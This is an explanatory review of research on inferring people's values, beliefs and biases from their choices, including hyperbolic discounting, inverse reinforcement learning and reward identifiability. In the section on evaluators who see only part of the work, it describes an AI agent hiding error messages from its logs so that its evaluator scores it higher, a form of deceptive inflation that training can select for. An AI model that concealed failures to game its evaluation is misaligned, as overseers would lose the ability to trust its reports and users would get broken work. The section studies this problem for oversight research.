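The estimated extra weight on rallies, $\beta - 1$, was positive for 119 of 151 players, and significantly so for 76 of them. According to the model, caring only about winning would raise the share of service points these players win by 0.4 percentage points. This would raise their chance of winning a match by 2.4 percentage points, and their expected prize money at the 2025 US Open by $33,000.

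One study assumes the players' goal and infers that they hold false beliefs, while the other assumes that players are competent and infers that they also value rallies. Both could be right, since aiming a serve and deciding how hard to hit it are different decisions. But a player who doesn't enjoy rallies would also serve cautiously if he overestimated how often a harder second serve would miss. Dupuy points to players who say they want to enjoy themselves on court, and to evidence that top players spend about 90% of their training time on rallies from the back of the court. Neither shows that a player would give up points to have a rally. A coach would want to know which explanation is right, because showing a player his real odds would change his serve only if he had misjudged them.

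### Learning a false picture of the world

Most people's goals are less obvious than a tennis player's, but an analyst may know them on some occasions. Suppose the commuter's employer offers a bonus for arriving early during one week. The train is now worth 10 to her if it runs, the bus is still worth 4, and the analyst knows both numbers. If she thinks the train has a 90% chance of running, she will take it on 99% of those mornings, but if she thinks the chance is 30%, she will take it on only 27%. The analyst could infer her belief from a few such mornings, then put that value of $p$ into the equation for her ordinary mornings and solve for $u$.

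*Where Do You Think You're Going?* (Reddy, Dragan and Levine, 2018) turns this idea into an algorithm for tasks with many steps. The paper calls the transition probabilities that a person believes in her *internal dynamics*. The algorithm starts from recordings of a person doing several tasks with known rewards $R_1, \ldots, R_n$, and looks for one set of internal dynamics $T$ that explains all her choices. For each task $i$, it computes the action values $Q_i(s,a)$ from the reward in the usual way, but with a candidate $T$ in place of the real transition probabilities. The softmax rule then turns these values into predicted choices. The algorithm adjusts $T$ and the $Q_i$ together until the predictions match the recordings as closely as possible and the values are approximately consistent with $T$. An analyst can then use $T$ to interpret what the person does on a new task whose reward is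 unknown.

A single task isn't enough to identify a player's beliefs about what the buttons do. If she always has to reach the same door, assuming she thinks every button leads there would explain anything she presses. With several doors, the same beliefs have to explain why she presses different buttons for different doors. Reddy and colleagues also tried restricting $T$ to outcomes that some available action could really produce, so the player could be wrong only about which button produces which outcome. In a simulated grid world, the estimates became more accurate as the number of tasks grew, and the restriction helped when the player's beliefs were close to the truth.

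They then simulated someone who acts sensibly on badly mistaken beliefs. Standard IRL, which assumed she knew how the world worked, failed to learn her reward. It succeeded when the researchers gave it the internal dynamics their algorithm had learned from other tasks. A method that tried to learn her reward and beliefs together did better than random but much worse than their method.

They also tested the algorithm on 12 people playing Lunar Lander, a video game in which the player fires thrusters to land a spacecraft between two flags. The landing site could be in any of nine places, which gave them nine tasks with a known goal. Players crashed often and seemed to underestimate gravity. In the internal dynamics that best explained their play, the game ran slower than it really did.

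The researchers then used these internal dynamics to help the players. At each moment, the software worked out where the player's action would have taken the spacecraft under the physics she seemed to believe in, then carried out the action that would come closest to that result in the real game. Players landed successfully more often and crashed less. They rated whether the game carried out their intended actions on a seven-point scale, giving an average of 5.25 with assistance and 2.75 without.

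This doesn't prove that the players had false beliefs. Someone who knows exactly how fast the spacecraft falls, but can't react in time, would also play as if the game were slower. The assistance reduced the spacecraft's average speed by 30%, which would help a slow player as much as a misinformed one. Reddy and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows the players' true beliefs, and take the success of the assistance as evidence that the model is accurate. The distinction may not matter for landing the spacecraft, but it does for teaching the player, because a lesson about gravity won't speed up a slow player's reactions.

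### Motives and moral outlooks in simulated agents

Researchers studying people rarely have the right answers to check their inferences against. Starace and Soule avoided this problem in *Behavioral Inference at Scale* by studying copies of Llama 3.1-8B, a language model made by Meta, playing characters in a text-based dungeon game. They gave each character one of four motives (wealth, safety, exploration or speed) and one of nine "belief systems", and trained classifiers to recover both from its actions.

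The classifiers identified the motive 98 to 100% of the time but the belief system at most 34% of the time, compared with 11% for guessing. The belief systems were moral outlooks from the game Dungeons & Dragons, such as "lawful good" and "chaotic evil". These are closer to values than to factual beliefs like those about a timetable, so the result doesn't show that factual beliefs are harder to infer than goals.

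It does show that something is much easier to infer when it affects behaviour in a distinctive way. A character who wants wealth will pick up a heavy golden idol, and one who wants speed will leave it behind. Helping a stranger is less informative, because a character might do it out of compassion, to follow a rule or to keep a balance between good and evil. Cruelty has fewer explanations, and the classifiers recognised evil characters more often than good ones (43% against 30.5%).

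The near-perfect figure for motives probably overstates how well an observer could identify them in other settings. Starace and Soule designed the treasures to bring out differences in motive, and kept only the games in which the character had followed its assigned profile closely enough. When they applied the same classifiers to characters played by three other language models, accuracy fell to about 60% for motives and to between 11 and 22% for moral outlooks.

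### Evaluators who see only part of the work

People who evaluate AI systems also act on their own beliefs. Xing's model of attention covers raters who could find an error if they looked hard enough. But sometimes the information isn't on the screen, because the rater sees only a summary or a log and has to guess what the system did.

An evaluator scores two AI agents that install software. A working installation is worth 10 to her and a broken one is worth 0, but she sees only the log. Agent A succeeds 70% of the time and leaves the error messages in the log when it fails. Agent B succeeds 60% of the time and always hides the error messages. If she thinks a clean log means a 90% chance of success, she will score every clean log at 9 and every log with errors at 0. Agent B then gets an average score of 9 and agent A gets 6.3, although A is worth an average of 7 to her and B only 6. A developer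 who trains for high scores will end up with agent B.

Lang and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, analysed this problem for reinforcement learning from human feedback. They modelled the evaluator as a softmax chooser who scores what she sees, $o$, by what she thinks probably happened:

$$\hat G(o) = \sum_{\tau} B(\tau|o)\,G(\tau).$$

Here $\tau$ is a full history of what the agent did, $G(\tau)$ is what that history is really worth to her, and $B(\tau|o)$ is the probability she gives it after seeing $o$. Training that ignores her limited view maximises the average of $\hat G$ instead of the average of $G$. The two are related by

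$$\text{average } \hat G = \text{average } G + \text{overestimation} - \text{underestimation},$$

where overestimation is the average amount by which she scores histories too high, and underestimation the average amount by which she scores them too low.

Suppose training finds the agent with the highest average score, but that agent is worth less to the evaluator than the best one available. Then it must have more overestimation than the best agent, less underestimation, or both. Agent B has an overestimation of 3.6, while agent A has none. Lang and colleagues call an increase in overestimation *deceptive inflation*. They call it *overjustification* when an agent reduces underestimation in a way that leaves the evaluator worse off, for example by filling the log with details she doesn't need to reassure her. Neither requires an intention to deceive, because training for high scores is enough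 to select either behaviour.

If developers know what the evaluator believes, they can sometimes work out what she values. Write $u$ for the worth of a working installation and $v$ for that of a broken one. Her score of 9 for a clean log means $0.9u + 0.1v = 9$. If she also gives 0 to logs that show a failure, then $v = 0$ and $u = 10$. But if every log she sees is clean, an evaluator who doesn't care whether the software works, with $u = v = 9$, would give the same scores. Lang and colleagues proved more generally that feedback determines the worth of every history up to a constant in some cases, while in others ambiguity remains even when the developers know the evaluator's beliefs perfectly.

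Developers don't know an evaluator's beliefs perfectly. In *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, Lang and Forré (2025) asked how much they need to know. Scalable oversight means supervising AI systems whose work is too complex for people to check directly. Lang and Forré's condition, *belief model covering*, requires only a model flexible enough to represent the evaluator's real beliefs, among others. As a preliminary proposal, they suggest adapting a large AI model so that its internal representations mimic what an evaluator believes about an agent's behaviour. Developers could then interpret her scores based on what she thought had happened. But if the adapted model detected a hidden failure that she had missed, developers would misread her score of 9 as a rating of software she knew was broken.

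## Inferring values, beliefs and biases together

The softmax rule allows for random mistakes but not systematic ones. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2016), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, give the example of someone who smokes every day, wishes she could quit and regrets smoking. Suppose she smokes after dinner on 19 evenings out of 20. Under the softmax rule, smoking is worth $\log 19 \approx 2.94$ noise units more to her than not smoking. If she preferred not to smoke by one unit, she would still smoke on about 27% of evenings, and the chance of 19 or more such evenings in 20 would be less than one in a billion.

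In an interview with Daniel Filan, the AI researcher Rohin Shah, who has worked on this problem, said that a softmax model could assign a smoker her true preference, which is not to smoke, only by treating her lapses as coin tosses that come up tails every time. The model fits far better if it assigns her a preference for smoking. It will also predict her behaviour well, because she will probably smoke tomorrow, so checking its predictions won't expose the error.

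Evans and colleagues instead included errors in their model of how a person plans, then inferred the person's errors, beliefs and preferences together from the same actions. Besides false beliefs, their model covers one systematic bias, which makes people abandon their own plans.

### Preferences that reverse as the moment approaches

With an ordinary discount factor of 0.9 a day, $110 tomorrow is worth $99 today, so a person would rather have $100 now. She would also choose $100 in 30 days over $110 in 31, because the extra 30 days shrink both amounts by the same proportion.

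Many people would take the $100 today but wait for the $110 when both payments are a month off. *Hyperbolic discounting* describes this pattern by multiplying the value of anything $d$ days away by

$$\frac{1}{1+kd},$$

where $k$ sets how steeply she discounts. With $k=1$, $110 tomorrow counts as only $55, well below $100 now. A month ahead, the $100 counts as 100/31 = 3.23 and the $110 as 110/32 = 3.44, so she plans to wait. The two are level when the earlier payment is nine days away, and after that she wants the $100.

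The smoker's wish to quit can have the same source. Suppose a cigarette gives her 4 units of pleasure immediately and reduces her pleasure by 6 units the next day. A cigarette tonight is worth 4 − 6/2 = 1, so she smokes it. A cigarette ten days from now is worth 4/11 − 6/12 = −0.14, so she sincerely plans to have stopped by then. When that day comes, a cigarette will again be worth 1, so she will break her plan even if there is no noise in her choices.

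Evans and colleagues take her preferences to be the utilities before discounting, which here total 4 − 6 = −2 for each cigarette. This is also a normative assumption, because her choices would look the same if pleasure today simply mattered more to her than discomfort tomorrow.

### Naive and sophisticated planners

People with this bias differ in whether they anticipate it. A *naive* planner expects her future self to rank the options as she does now, while a *sophisticated* planner knows that she will be tempted and plans around it. Evans and colleagues take the distinction from the economists O'Donoghue and Rabin (1999) and illustrate it with two people looking for lunch on a small grid of streets with a Vegetarian Cafe, a Noodle Shop and two identical branches of a Donut Store.

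Alice sets off on the shortest route to the Cafe. The route passes a Donut Store, and at the last moment she goes in and has a donut. If she had wanted a donut all along, she would have gone to the store's other branch, which was closer to where she started. So her route is poor whichever food she prefers.

An example with made-up numbers illustrates how a naive planner ends up at the Donut Store on the way to the Cafe. Let a donut be worth 10 and lunch at the Cafe 18, with $k = 1$ per step. At the start, the Cafe is 11 steps away, the Donut Store on the way is 9 and the other branch is 8. The Cafe's discounted value is 18/(1 + 11) = 1.5 and the nearest donut's is 10/(1 + 8) = 1.11, so Alice heads for the Cafe. Eight steps later, the donut is 1 step away, with a discounted value of 10/(1 + 1) = 5, and the Cafe is 3 steps away, with a discounted value of 18/(1 + 3) = 4.5, so she stops for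 the donut.

Beth has the same tastes but foresees this, so she takes a 13-step detour that avoids the Donut Store. The Cafe's discounted value is then 18/14 = 1.29, still more than a donut's. If there were no detour, she would go to the nearer Donut Store, since she knows she would give in. She could trust herself to walk past the donuts only if the Cafe were worth more than 20.

In symbols, a planner of either type values an action $a$ in state $s$, seen from $d$ steps ahead, at

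$$EU_{s,d}[a] = \frac{1}{1+kd}\,U(s,a) + E\big[EU_{s',d+1}[a']\big],$$

where $U$ is her utility function, the equivalent of a reward function, and $s'$ and $a'$ are the next state and her next action. She chooses by the softmax rule. The types differ only in how they predict $a'$. Alice predicts it using the delay $d+1$, as if her later self will still be looking from a distance. Beth predicts it using a delay of 0, which is how her later self will really choose.

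### Working back from the route

An analyst who sees only the routes has to infer everything else. Evans and colleagues describe a person by five components:

| Component | For Alice and Beth |
|---|---|
| Beliefs, $p(s)$ | How likely she thinks each restaurant is to be open |
| Utilities, $U$ | What each restaurant is worth to her |
| Type, $Y$ | Whether she discounts hyperbolically and, if so, whether she is naive or sophisticated |
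| Discount rate, $k$ | How strongly nearby rewards tempt her |
| Noise, $\alpha$ | How reliably she picks the better action (higher means less noise) |

Together these form the tuple $\theta = (p(s), U, Y, k, \alpha)$. For any candidate $\theta$, a computer can work out how such a person would plan and how probable each observed step would be. Multiplying those probabilities gives the likelihood of the whole route, and Bayes' rule gives

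$$P(\theta \mid a_{0:T}) \propto P(a_{0:T} \mid \theta)\,P(\theta),$$

where $a_{0:T}$ is the observed sequence of actions. Evans and colleagues gave every component a uniform prior within fixed limits, divided the continuous ones into a grid of values, and computed the result for every combination.

If Alice knows all the facts, her route means she is either very noisy or naive. If she is naive, she must like the Cafe enough to set out for it, but not so much that she resists the donut. Using the numbers above and ignoring noise, the Cafe must be worth between 13.3 and 20.

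A choice has more possible explanations if the model doesn't assume that the person knows the facts. Suppose the Noodle Shop, which lies along Beth's route, is closed. She may have been avoiding temptation, or she may have wanted noodles and gone to the Cafe when she found the shop shut. The posterior links her beliefs to her tastes, because the more certain she was that the shop was open, the more her route suggests that she likes noodles. If she thought it was closed, her route is no evidence about whether she likes them.

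The model's inference differs most clearly from a count of choices in an example where one person has lunch three times. She has donuts twice and goes to the Cafe once, when she takes the long way round. The model gives a probability of 0.59 (±0.05) that she prefers the Cafe. A model without hyperbolic discounting infers that she prefers donuts and has to treat the trip to the Cafe as noise.

The single detour can outweigh two donuts because someone who loves donuts has no reason to avoid a donut shop, whereas someone who prefers the Cafe may well give in when she passes one. Still, 0.59 is close to even, and it rises if the analyst initially assumes that high noise is unlikely. The conclusion therefore depends partly on an assumption about how noisy her choices are. An assistant that has seen only these three lunches would do better to ask her.

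### Comparing the model with human judges

Evans and colleagues tested these inferences by asking people to interpret the same routes. In their first experiment, 120 people saw either Alice's route or Beth's. They knew that Alice or Beth had accurate information, and they had seen two earlier lunches that suggested a preference for the Cafe. They then rated four explanations from 1 to 3. Giving in to temptation was rated highest for Alice and avoiding temptation for Beth, ahead of explanations such as wanting a change or enjoying a long walk.

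The second experiment left out the earlier lunches and the assurance about what Alice and Beth knew. People wrote their own explanations, 31 for Alice's route and 40 for Beth's, and the researchers sorted these into categories that the model could score. The three most likely explanations for each route were the same for people and the model. Both ranked false beliefs and plain preferences above temptation. For example, some people thought Alice didn't know about the closer Donut Store or preferred the second one.

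The model ranks temptation lower because temptation explains Alice's route only if the utilities fall in a narrow range. In the worked example, if the Cafe's utility could be anything from 0 to 40, temptation would explain the route for only a sixth of that range.

In the third experiment, 50 people saw the three lunches and judged which food the person preferred. The Cafe got 54% of the answers, compared with 59% from the model. Evans and colleagues describe this as a majority, but their margin of ±7 points includes an even split. If each judge answered once, a standard 95% margin would be about ±14. The result is better evidence that people don't simply count choices, since the person chose donuts twice and the Cafe once.

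Agreement with human judges shows that the model interprets these routes much as people do, but not that either interpretation is correct, because Alice and Beth are invented and there is no fact about what they wanted. If people attribute other people's choices to temptation too often, a model that matches their judgments will too. The setting was also familiar to the judges, and in the first experiment they chose among explanations that the researchers had supplied. Evans and colleagues call for other standards of success. One approach is to study real people whose goals the researchers know, as Reddy and colleagues did with Lunar Lander.

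### Present bias in real decisions

Economists have looked for this bias in field data, usually with a simpler formula. *Quasi-hyperbolic discounting* multiplies the value of everything later than today by a single present-bias factor, in addition to an ordinary discount factor. With a present-bias factor of 0.6 and no other discounting, $110 tomorrow counts as $66, so a person would choose $100 today instead. If both payments are delayed by a month, they count as $66 and $60, and the person would choose the $110.

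The formula also allows for degrees of self-knowledge. Under the definition in *Identifying Dynamic Discrete Choice Models with Hyperbolic Discounting* (2021), a person whose true factor is 0.6 is sophisticated if she expects her future factor to be 0.6, partly naive if she expects 0.8, and completely naive if she expects 1.

Fang and Wang (2015) used a model of this kind to study women's decisions about mammograms, and later work applied similar models to welfare benefits and the demand for insecticide-treated mosquito nets. *Identifying Present-Biased Discount Functions in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) explains that these studies needed *exclusion restrictions*, which are assumptions that some factor changes the future consequences of a choice without changing its immediate appeal. The paper's own method assumes that people are sophisticated and doesn't readily extend to naive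 people.

The timing of a decision alone is weak evidence of present bias. A student who finishes an essay the night before it is due may be present-biased, or she may have had better things to do on every earlier evening. *Identifying Present-Bias from the Timing of Choices* (2019) concludes that telling these explanations apart requires detailed assumptions about how the costs and benefits of acting vary, and finds no convincing economic reason for such assumptions in most settings.

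Commitment is stronger evidence. If the smoker pays a friend to hold her cigarettes, she gives up options for no immediate gain, which makes sense if she expects to be tempted. But this identifies only people who know they are prone to temptation. A naive smoker, who is sure she will stop next week, sees no reason to pay the friend.

### Learning the bias instead of writing it in

Evans and colleagues had to decide in advance which biases to include. People have many other biases, and choosing the wrong one can distort the inferred values. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues tried to learn the whole planner from data in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (2019).

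They represented the planner as a neural network that takes a description of the environment and a reward function, and returns a policy. The network was a *value iteration network*, whose layers imitate the repeated calculation that finds an optimal policy in a small MDP. Because every part of it is differentiable, the same training method can adjust either the planner with the rewards fixed, or the rewards with the planner fixed, until the predicted behaviour matches the observed behaviour.

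Adjusting both freely fails, because a planner that always seeks the worst outcome, paired with the negative of the true reward, reproduces the behaviour of an optimal person exactly. Shah and colleagues therefore needed assumptions. They assumed throughout that a person plans in the same way in similar environments, which in practice meant using one network for all of them. They combined this with one of two further assumptions:

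- *Some rewards are known.* The network learns the planner from those tasks and carries it over to the rest, much as Reddy and colleagues did with players' beliefs.
- *The person is close to optimal.* The network first learns to imitate simulated optimal agents, then adjusts the planner and the rewards together to fit the person.

The strength of the second assumption is hard to determine. In the interview, Filan pointed out that it depends on how long and how fast the network trains after its optimal start. Shah said this was simply the first approach he had thought of, and agreed that penalising departures from optimality might be easier to control.

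The researchers tested the method on simulated people moving around random 14-by-14 grids, each with seven squares that carried a reward or penalty. One kind of simulated person was optimal. The others were naive, sophisticated, short-sighted, overconfident or underconfident about whether their moves would succeed. Each kind also had a version with softmax noise. To score an inferred reward, the researchers planned optimally for it and measured how much of the greatest possible true reward this earned. Averaging their results within the noiseless and noisy groups gives:

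| Method | Without noise | With noise | All 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network, assumes an optimal person | 87% | 47% | 67% |
| Network, assumes a softmax person | 75% | 85% | 80% |
| Learned planner, some rewards known | 87% | 92% | 90% |
| Learned planner, started near optimal | 84–87% | 86% | 85–86% |
| Exact planner, assumes an optimal person | 96% | 48% | 72% |

The ranges cover two versions of the final training step. Without the optimal start, that method earned close to nothing, between −4% and 3%.

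Learning the planner beat both fixed assumptions on average when all the methods used the same kind of network. But the network is an imperfect planner. When the person acted optimally, an exact calculation earned 98.1%, compared with 86.9% and 86.2% for the two learning methods. Shah and colleagues concluded that the loss from using the network is much larger than the benefit of learning the bias.

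Their results support that conclusion for people who choose without noise. For them, the exact planner did better than the learned planners even when it was wrong about the bias. For noisy people it did much worse, so a wrong assumption about noise could hurt performance more than either a wrong assumption about the bias or an imperfect network. The comparison did not include an exact planner that assumed the right amount of noise, which might have done better than all the others.

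A method could also score well without modeling bias accurately. Shah told Filan that success depended mostly on finding the best square in the grid, and a biased person often heads there anyway. Knowing some of the rewards helped less than he had expected. The planner could learn a distorted picture of how moves work, but the distortion was the same in every grid, unlike a person's mistake about one particular fact.

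Shah and colleagues did not test their technique on real people, and they acknowledge that people may plan differently in different kinds of task. Shah has since come to doubt that the technique will matter for making advanced AI safe. He still expects AI systems to infer what people want, but mainly by reading, conducting surveys and checking their plans with the people concerned.

### Writing in the form of a bias and fitting its strength

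Shah and colleagues recommended a compromise between fixed assumptions and unrestricted learning. An analyst can specify what kind of error people make and estimate its size from the data.

Banerjee, Cornelisse and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning*, did this for attention. Their simulated driver plans as if the only objects on the road were the ones she attends to. She tends to attend to an object if the improvement in her driving outweighs the mental effort, but she may also have a bias towards noticing or ignoring certain things. With a moderate bias against noticing ice, she drives over one icy patch and avoids another that is more dangerous. With a strong bias, she drives over both and risks sliding into parked cars. Standard IRL assumes that she has taken the ice into account, so it would tend to attribute her route to a taste for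 risk.

The researchers simulated 1,000 drivers and tried to recover each driver's biases from 125 trips. They recovered a bias about traffic cones, which carry a small penalty when hit, more accurately than one about parked cars. Hitting a parked car ends the trip, so drivers usually attend to parked cars whatever their bias, and the bias seldom shows in their driving. This is a problem for a safety system, because the errors with the worst consequences are the most important to detect.

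In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making*, Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2026) applied the middle way to data from 52 people crossing a simulated road on foot and 47 people overtaking cars on a simulated highway. Their model has one reward function and four planners. Each planner adds up rewards over a different number of steps and uses a learned estimate for anything later. Another network sets each planner's weight in each situation, so the modelled person can look further ahead at some moments than at others.

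On episodes held back for testing, the model's most probable action matched the person's 64.7% of the time in the crossing task, compared with 54.9% for a standard IRL method. In the highway task, the model matched 71.8% of the time and the standard method 62.9%. Letting foresight vary within an episode worked better than fixing it for the whole episode. Plain imitation predicted best, matching 68.9% of the time in the crossing task and 79.4% in the highway task.

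The model does separate values from behaviour in one useful way. In the crossing task, people waited more often than they stepped forward in six of the ten types of situation the researchers compared, but the inferred reward favoured stepping forward in all ten. The model treats waiting as a way to get across safely rather than as something people enjoy.

The new model predicted behavior better, but the rewards it inferred were not very different from the standard model's. The correlation between the two sets of rewards was about 0.75 in the crossing task and 0.86 in the highway task. Rewards from two training runs of the same method correlated only slightly more, at 0.80 to 0.85 in the crossing task and 0.83 to 0.88 in the highway task. So most of the improvement came from describing how people plan, and the study can't show whether the new rewards are closer to what people wanted.

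Evidence that the inferred foresight measures something real about people is also weak. In the crossing task, people whose foresight varied less reported more anxiety, but the correlation was only −0.30 and was no longer significant after Kim and colleagues controlled for task scores. They suggest testing this more directly by putting people under time pressure and seeing whether the inferred foresight shrinks.

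### Several errors at once, in language models

The most detailed recent example of joint inference studies language models. In *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026) had Gemma 4 31B, Muse Glimmer 30B and Qwen 3.8 27B play three games about sharing resources. They estimated how much weight each model gave to its own payoff, its partner's payoff, inequality and the environment, together with five features of its decision-making: how closely it followed the values of its options, how much it discounted the future, how often it looked only one step ahead, whether it tended to repeat itself, and how often it chose at random.

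The last few of these combine in the choice rule

$$P(a|s) = (1-\epsilon)\big[(1-\omega)\,p_{\text{full}}(a|s) + \omega\,p_{\text{one}}(a|s)\big] + \frac{\epsilon}{|A|}.$$

Here $\epsilon$ is the chance of a random choice among the $|A|$ actions, and $\omega$ is the chance of looking one step ahead. The softmax policies $p_{\text{full}}$ and $p_{\text{one}}$ describe a player who considers the whole game and one who considers only the current round, respectively. Both include the tendency to repeat the last action.

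In one of the games, values and foresight can lead to the same choice, but a good design can distinguish them. Suppose a player gets back 0.6 tokens for each token she contributes, and her partner gets 0.8. She loses 0.4 on each token, so a selfish player who considers only this round contributes nothing. But if the partner copies her previous move, each token she contributes now also brings her 0.8 next round, so a selfish player who looks ahead will contribute too. If the partner's moves are fixed, or it is the final round, looking ahead gives her no reason to contribute, so contributing is evidence that she cares about the partner. Abels and colleagues varied the partner's rule and the number of rounds across 500 scenarios for each game.

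They also told the models what to value, which is hard to do with people. They wrote 24 sets of instructions, such as to care only about the environment, and compared the inferred weights with the intended ones. The correlations were between 0.87 and 0.92 in the three games. The inferred weights reflected finer differences less accurately. Models told to give their material payoff a weight of one third or one half had almost the same inferred weight, 0.47 and 0.48. Models told to care only about the environment had an inferred environmental weight of 0.99 in one game and 0.42 in another, where restraint can also raise the player's own payoff.

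A mismatch like that could mean that the inference is wrong or that the model didn't follow its instructions. Testing predictions helps somewhat to distinguish the two. The joint model predicted unseen choices better than a version that fixed the preferences as instructed and fitted only the errors, and better than one that fitted only the preferences and assumed near-perfect planning. When the researchers applied the fitted preferences and errors to a different game, the predictions were usually at least as accurate as those made by assuming an optimal player with the instructed preferences.

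Even so, Abels and colleagues say that joint estimation "does not establish a unique separation between preferences and decision-making". They also removed one source of ambiguity by telling each model exactly how its partner would play. Otherwise, a model that wrongly predicted its partner would be selfish could look selfish itself.

Each game also began in a fresh conversation, so a model could not carry over what it had learned from one game to the next. People do learn, but *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) points out that earlier methods, including those of Evans and colleagues and of Reddy and colleagues, assume that a person's policy stays the same over time. After buying donuts she hadn't planned to buy a few times, Alice might start taking Beth's detour. A model that gives her one fixed type would have to treat the change as noise or as a new preference for long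 walks.

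## Why behaviour alone does not fix a person's values

The methods described so far worked from limited records, in one case just three lunches, and relied on assumptions to fill the gaps. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, considered whether a much longer record would make those assumptions unnecessary. He imagined giving an analyst unlimited computing power and a complete table of what a person would do after any sequence of observations, then asking for any reasonable approximation to what the person wants. Christiano calls this the *easy goal inference problem* because real analysts have far less to go on, and he considers even this version wide open.

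The commuter's table would cover every experiment described so far, including what she does after reading the timetable, after a £1 rise in the bus fare and after the city opens a tram line. It would also include her answers to questions about what she prefers. Suppose the table shows that she would call the train better but take the bus. She may prefer the train and fail to act on that preference, or she may be wrong about which she prefers. Both explanations fit the whole table.

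A helper that only has to do as well as the person it helps can copy her choices. To do better, it must sometimes choose differently, and when it should do so depends on which of her choices are mistakes. Christiano therefore calls the model of her mistakes "the main affair".

Suppose a commuter takes the bus from Monday to Thursday and the train on Fridays. If the bus rides are mistakes, a helper should send her by train all week, but if the train ride is the mistake, it should send her by bus. A model that makes either assumption can predict her choices perfectly, so the usual way of improving a machine learning model, making its predictions more accurate, won't show which assumption is right.

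Most current models of human error are simple, like the softmax rule. Christiano accepts that they work in narrow domains where people are nearly rational, such as driving from one place to another, but doubts that they would work for designing a city or running a company. He argues that people are not rational agents with some noise added, and that a full account of their imperfections would probably be as hard to write as a full model of their behaviour. Cognitive scientists might produce such an account, but he thinks they are more likely to find that the question was badly defined.

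Even when a person makes no mistakes, her behaviour leaves some doubt about her rewards. Experiments can remove much of this doubt, which is also easier to describe than the doubt that mistakes add.

### Rewards that fit equally well

Suppose that the commuter has accurate beliefs and plans ahead correctly. Her choices vary only because of private reasons that the analyst can't see, so they follow the softmax rule, and the analyst knows her noise level $\sigma$ and discount factor $\beta$. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, found every reward function that would produce her policy $\pi$. Choose any function $v$ that gives each state a number. Then the reward function

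$$r(s,a) = \sigma \log \pi(a|s) + v(s) - \beta \sum_{s'} p(s'|s,a)\,v(s')$$

produces $\pi$, and $v(s)$ is the value to her of being in state $s$. Every reward function that produces $\pi$ has this form.

The formula leaves one free number per state. If there are 100 states with two actions each, the analyst needs to infer 200 rewards but has only 100 independent probabilities, since the two probabilities in each state must add up to 1. The other 100 numbers are the values $v(s)$, which the person's choices don't reveal.

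Setting $v$ to zero everywhere gives $r = \sigma \log \pi$, which Rawat and Rust call the trivial estimator. If a commuter takes the bus on 80% of mornings and the train on the rest, the estimator assigns a reward of log 0.8 = −0.22 to the bus and log 0.2 = −1.61 to the train, in units of the noise scale $\sigma$. These rewards reproduce how often she chooses each one exactly, whatever her real reasons are.

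Suppose, as in an earlier example, that a commuter prefers the bus ride itself by 3.19 units. The train gets her to work early and the bus gets her there late, and she values arriving early 2 units more than arriving late. The city then opens a bus lane, so the bus arrives early too.

| | Her real reward | Log of the policy |
|---|---|---|
| Bus ride | 3.19 | −0.22 |
| Train ride | 0 | −1.61 |
| Arriving early | 2 | 0 |
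| Arriving late | 0 | 0 |
| Predicted bus share before the bus lane | 80% | 80% |
| Predicted bus share after the bus lane | 96% | 80% |

A reward function equal to the logarithm of the policy assigns the value of arriving early to the train ride. It doesn't reward early arrival itself, so it can't predict that a faster bus will attract her. An analyst who relied on it would tell the city that the bus lane would make no difference to her, as would an analyst who copied her old choices.

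Any two reward functions in the family differ by what Ng and colleagues (1999) called *potential-based reward shaping*. As Rawat and Rust explain, for any function $h$ of the state, the reward function

$$\tilde r(s,a) = r(s,a) - h(s) + \beta\,E\big[h(s')\,\big|\,s,a\big]$$

leads to the same policy as $r$. Here $E$ averages over the states that the action may lead to. The change works like paying her in advance for the situation she is about to enter, then taking the money back with interest when she leaves it. The payments cancel over time, apart from a fixed amount for the state she starts in, so they don't affect her choices.

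However, the payments cancel only if the analyst calculates them with the right transition probabilities. The bus lane changes when she arrives by bus, but the logarithm of her old policy still reflects the old arrival times. Reward functions that predict the same present behaviour can therefore predict different behaviour in a new environment.

Her behaviour also gives no information about rewards in situations she never reaches. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extended these results to continuous states and actions. It found that, in a fixed environment, the reward can still be identified only up to potential-based shaping and changes to rewards in situations that never occur.

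### Narrowing down the rewards

Economists often supply the missing information by choosing an *anchor action* in each state and assuming that they know its reward. They can then calculate the other rewards from the policy. If the analyst knows that the train ride and arriving late are each worth 0 and that arriving early is worth 2, they can use the commuter's 80% bus share to calculate the bus ride's correct value, 3.19.

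Rawat and Rust warn that this assumption can mislead, because a wrong anchor can fit the data perfectly. If the analyst assumes that arriving early is worth no more than arriving late, the estimated value of the bus ride is 1.39. The model then reproduces her present bus share exactly and predicts that she will still take the bus on 80% of mornings after the bus lane opens. Analysts can also restrict the reward to a few features, such as minutes and fare, which leaves fewer numbers to estimate. But this helps only if the features include everything she cares about.

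The calculation also requires her beliefs about the transition probabilities. Economists usually assume *rational expectations*, meaning that her beliefs match the real probabilities, which they can estimate from data. Without this assumption, her beliefs must be inferred too. In the example with 100 states and two actions, they consist of 20,000 transition probabilities, and 100 choice probabilities can't determine both these and her rewards. Different combinations of beliefs and rewards can then explain the same choices, as with the commuter who doubted that the train would run.

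Experiments can replace some assumptions. Let $x$ be how much more she likes the bus ride than the train ride, and $y$ how much more she values arriving early than late. Before the bus lane opens, her choices give $x - 0.9y = 1.39$. Once it opens, both options get her there early, so $y$ drops out, and her new bus share of 96% gives $x = 3.19$ and therefore $y = 2$.

Cao and colleagues proved a general version of this. If an analyst observes people acting on the same reward function in two sufficiently different environments, or with two different discount factors that separate their present and future rewards well enough, the reward is identifiable up to a constant. Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turned this condition into a test that a computer can easily run. Each environment gives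 its own formula for the same reward, so the two formulas must be equal for every state and action:

$$\sigma \log \pi_1(a|s) + v_1(s) - \beta_1 \sum_{s'} p_1(s'|s,a)\,v_1(s') = \sigma \log \pi_2(a|s) + v_2(s) - \beta_2 \sum_{s'} p_2(s'|s,a)\,v_2(s').$$

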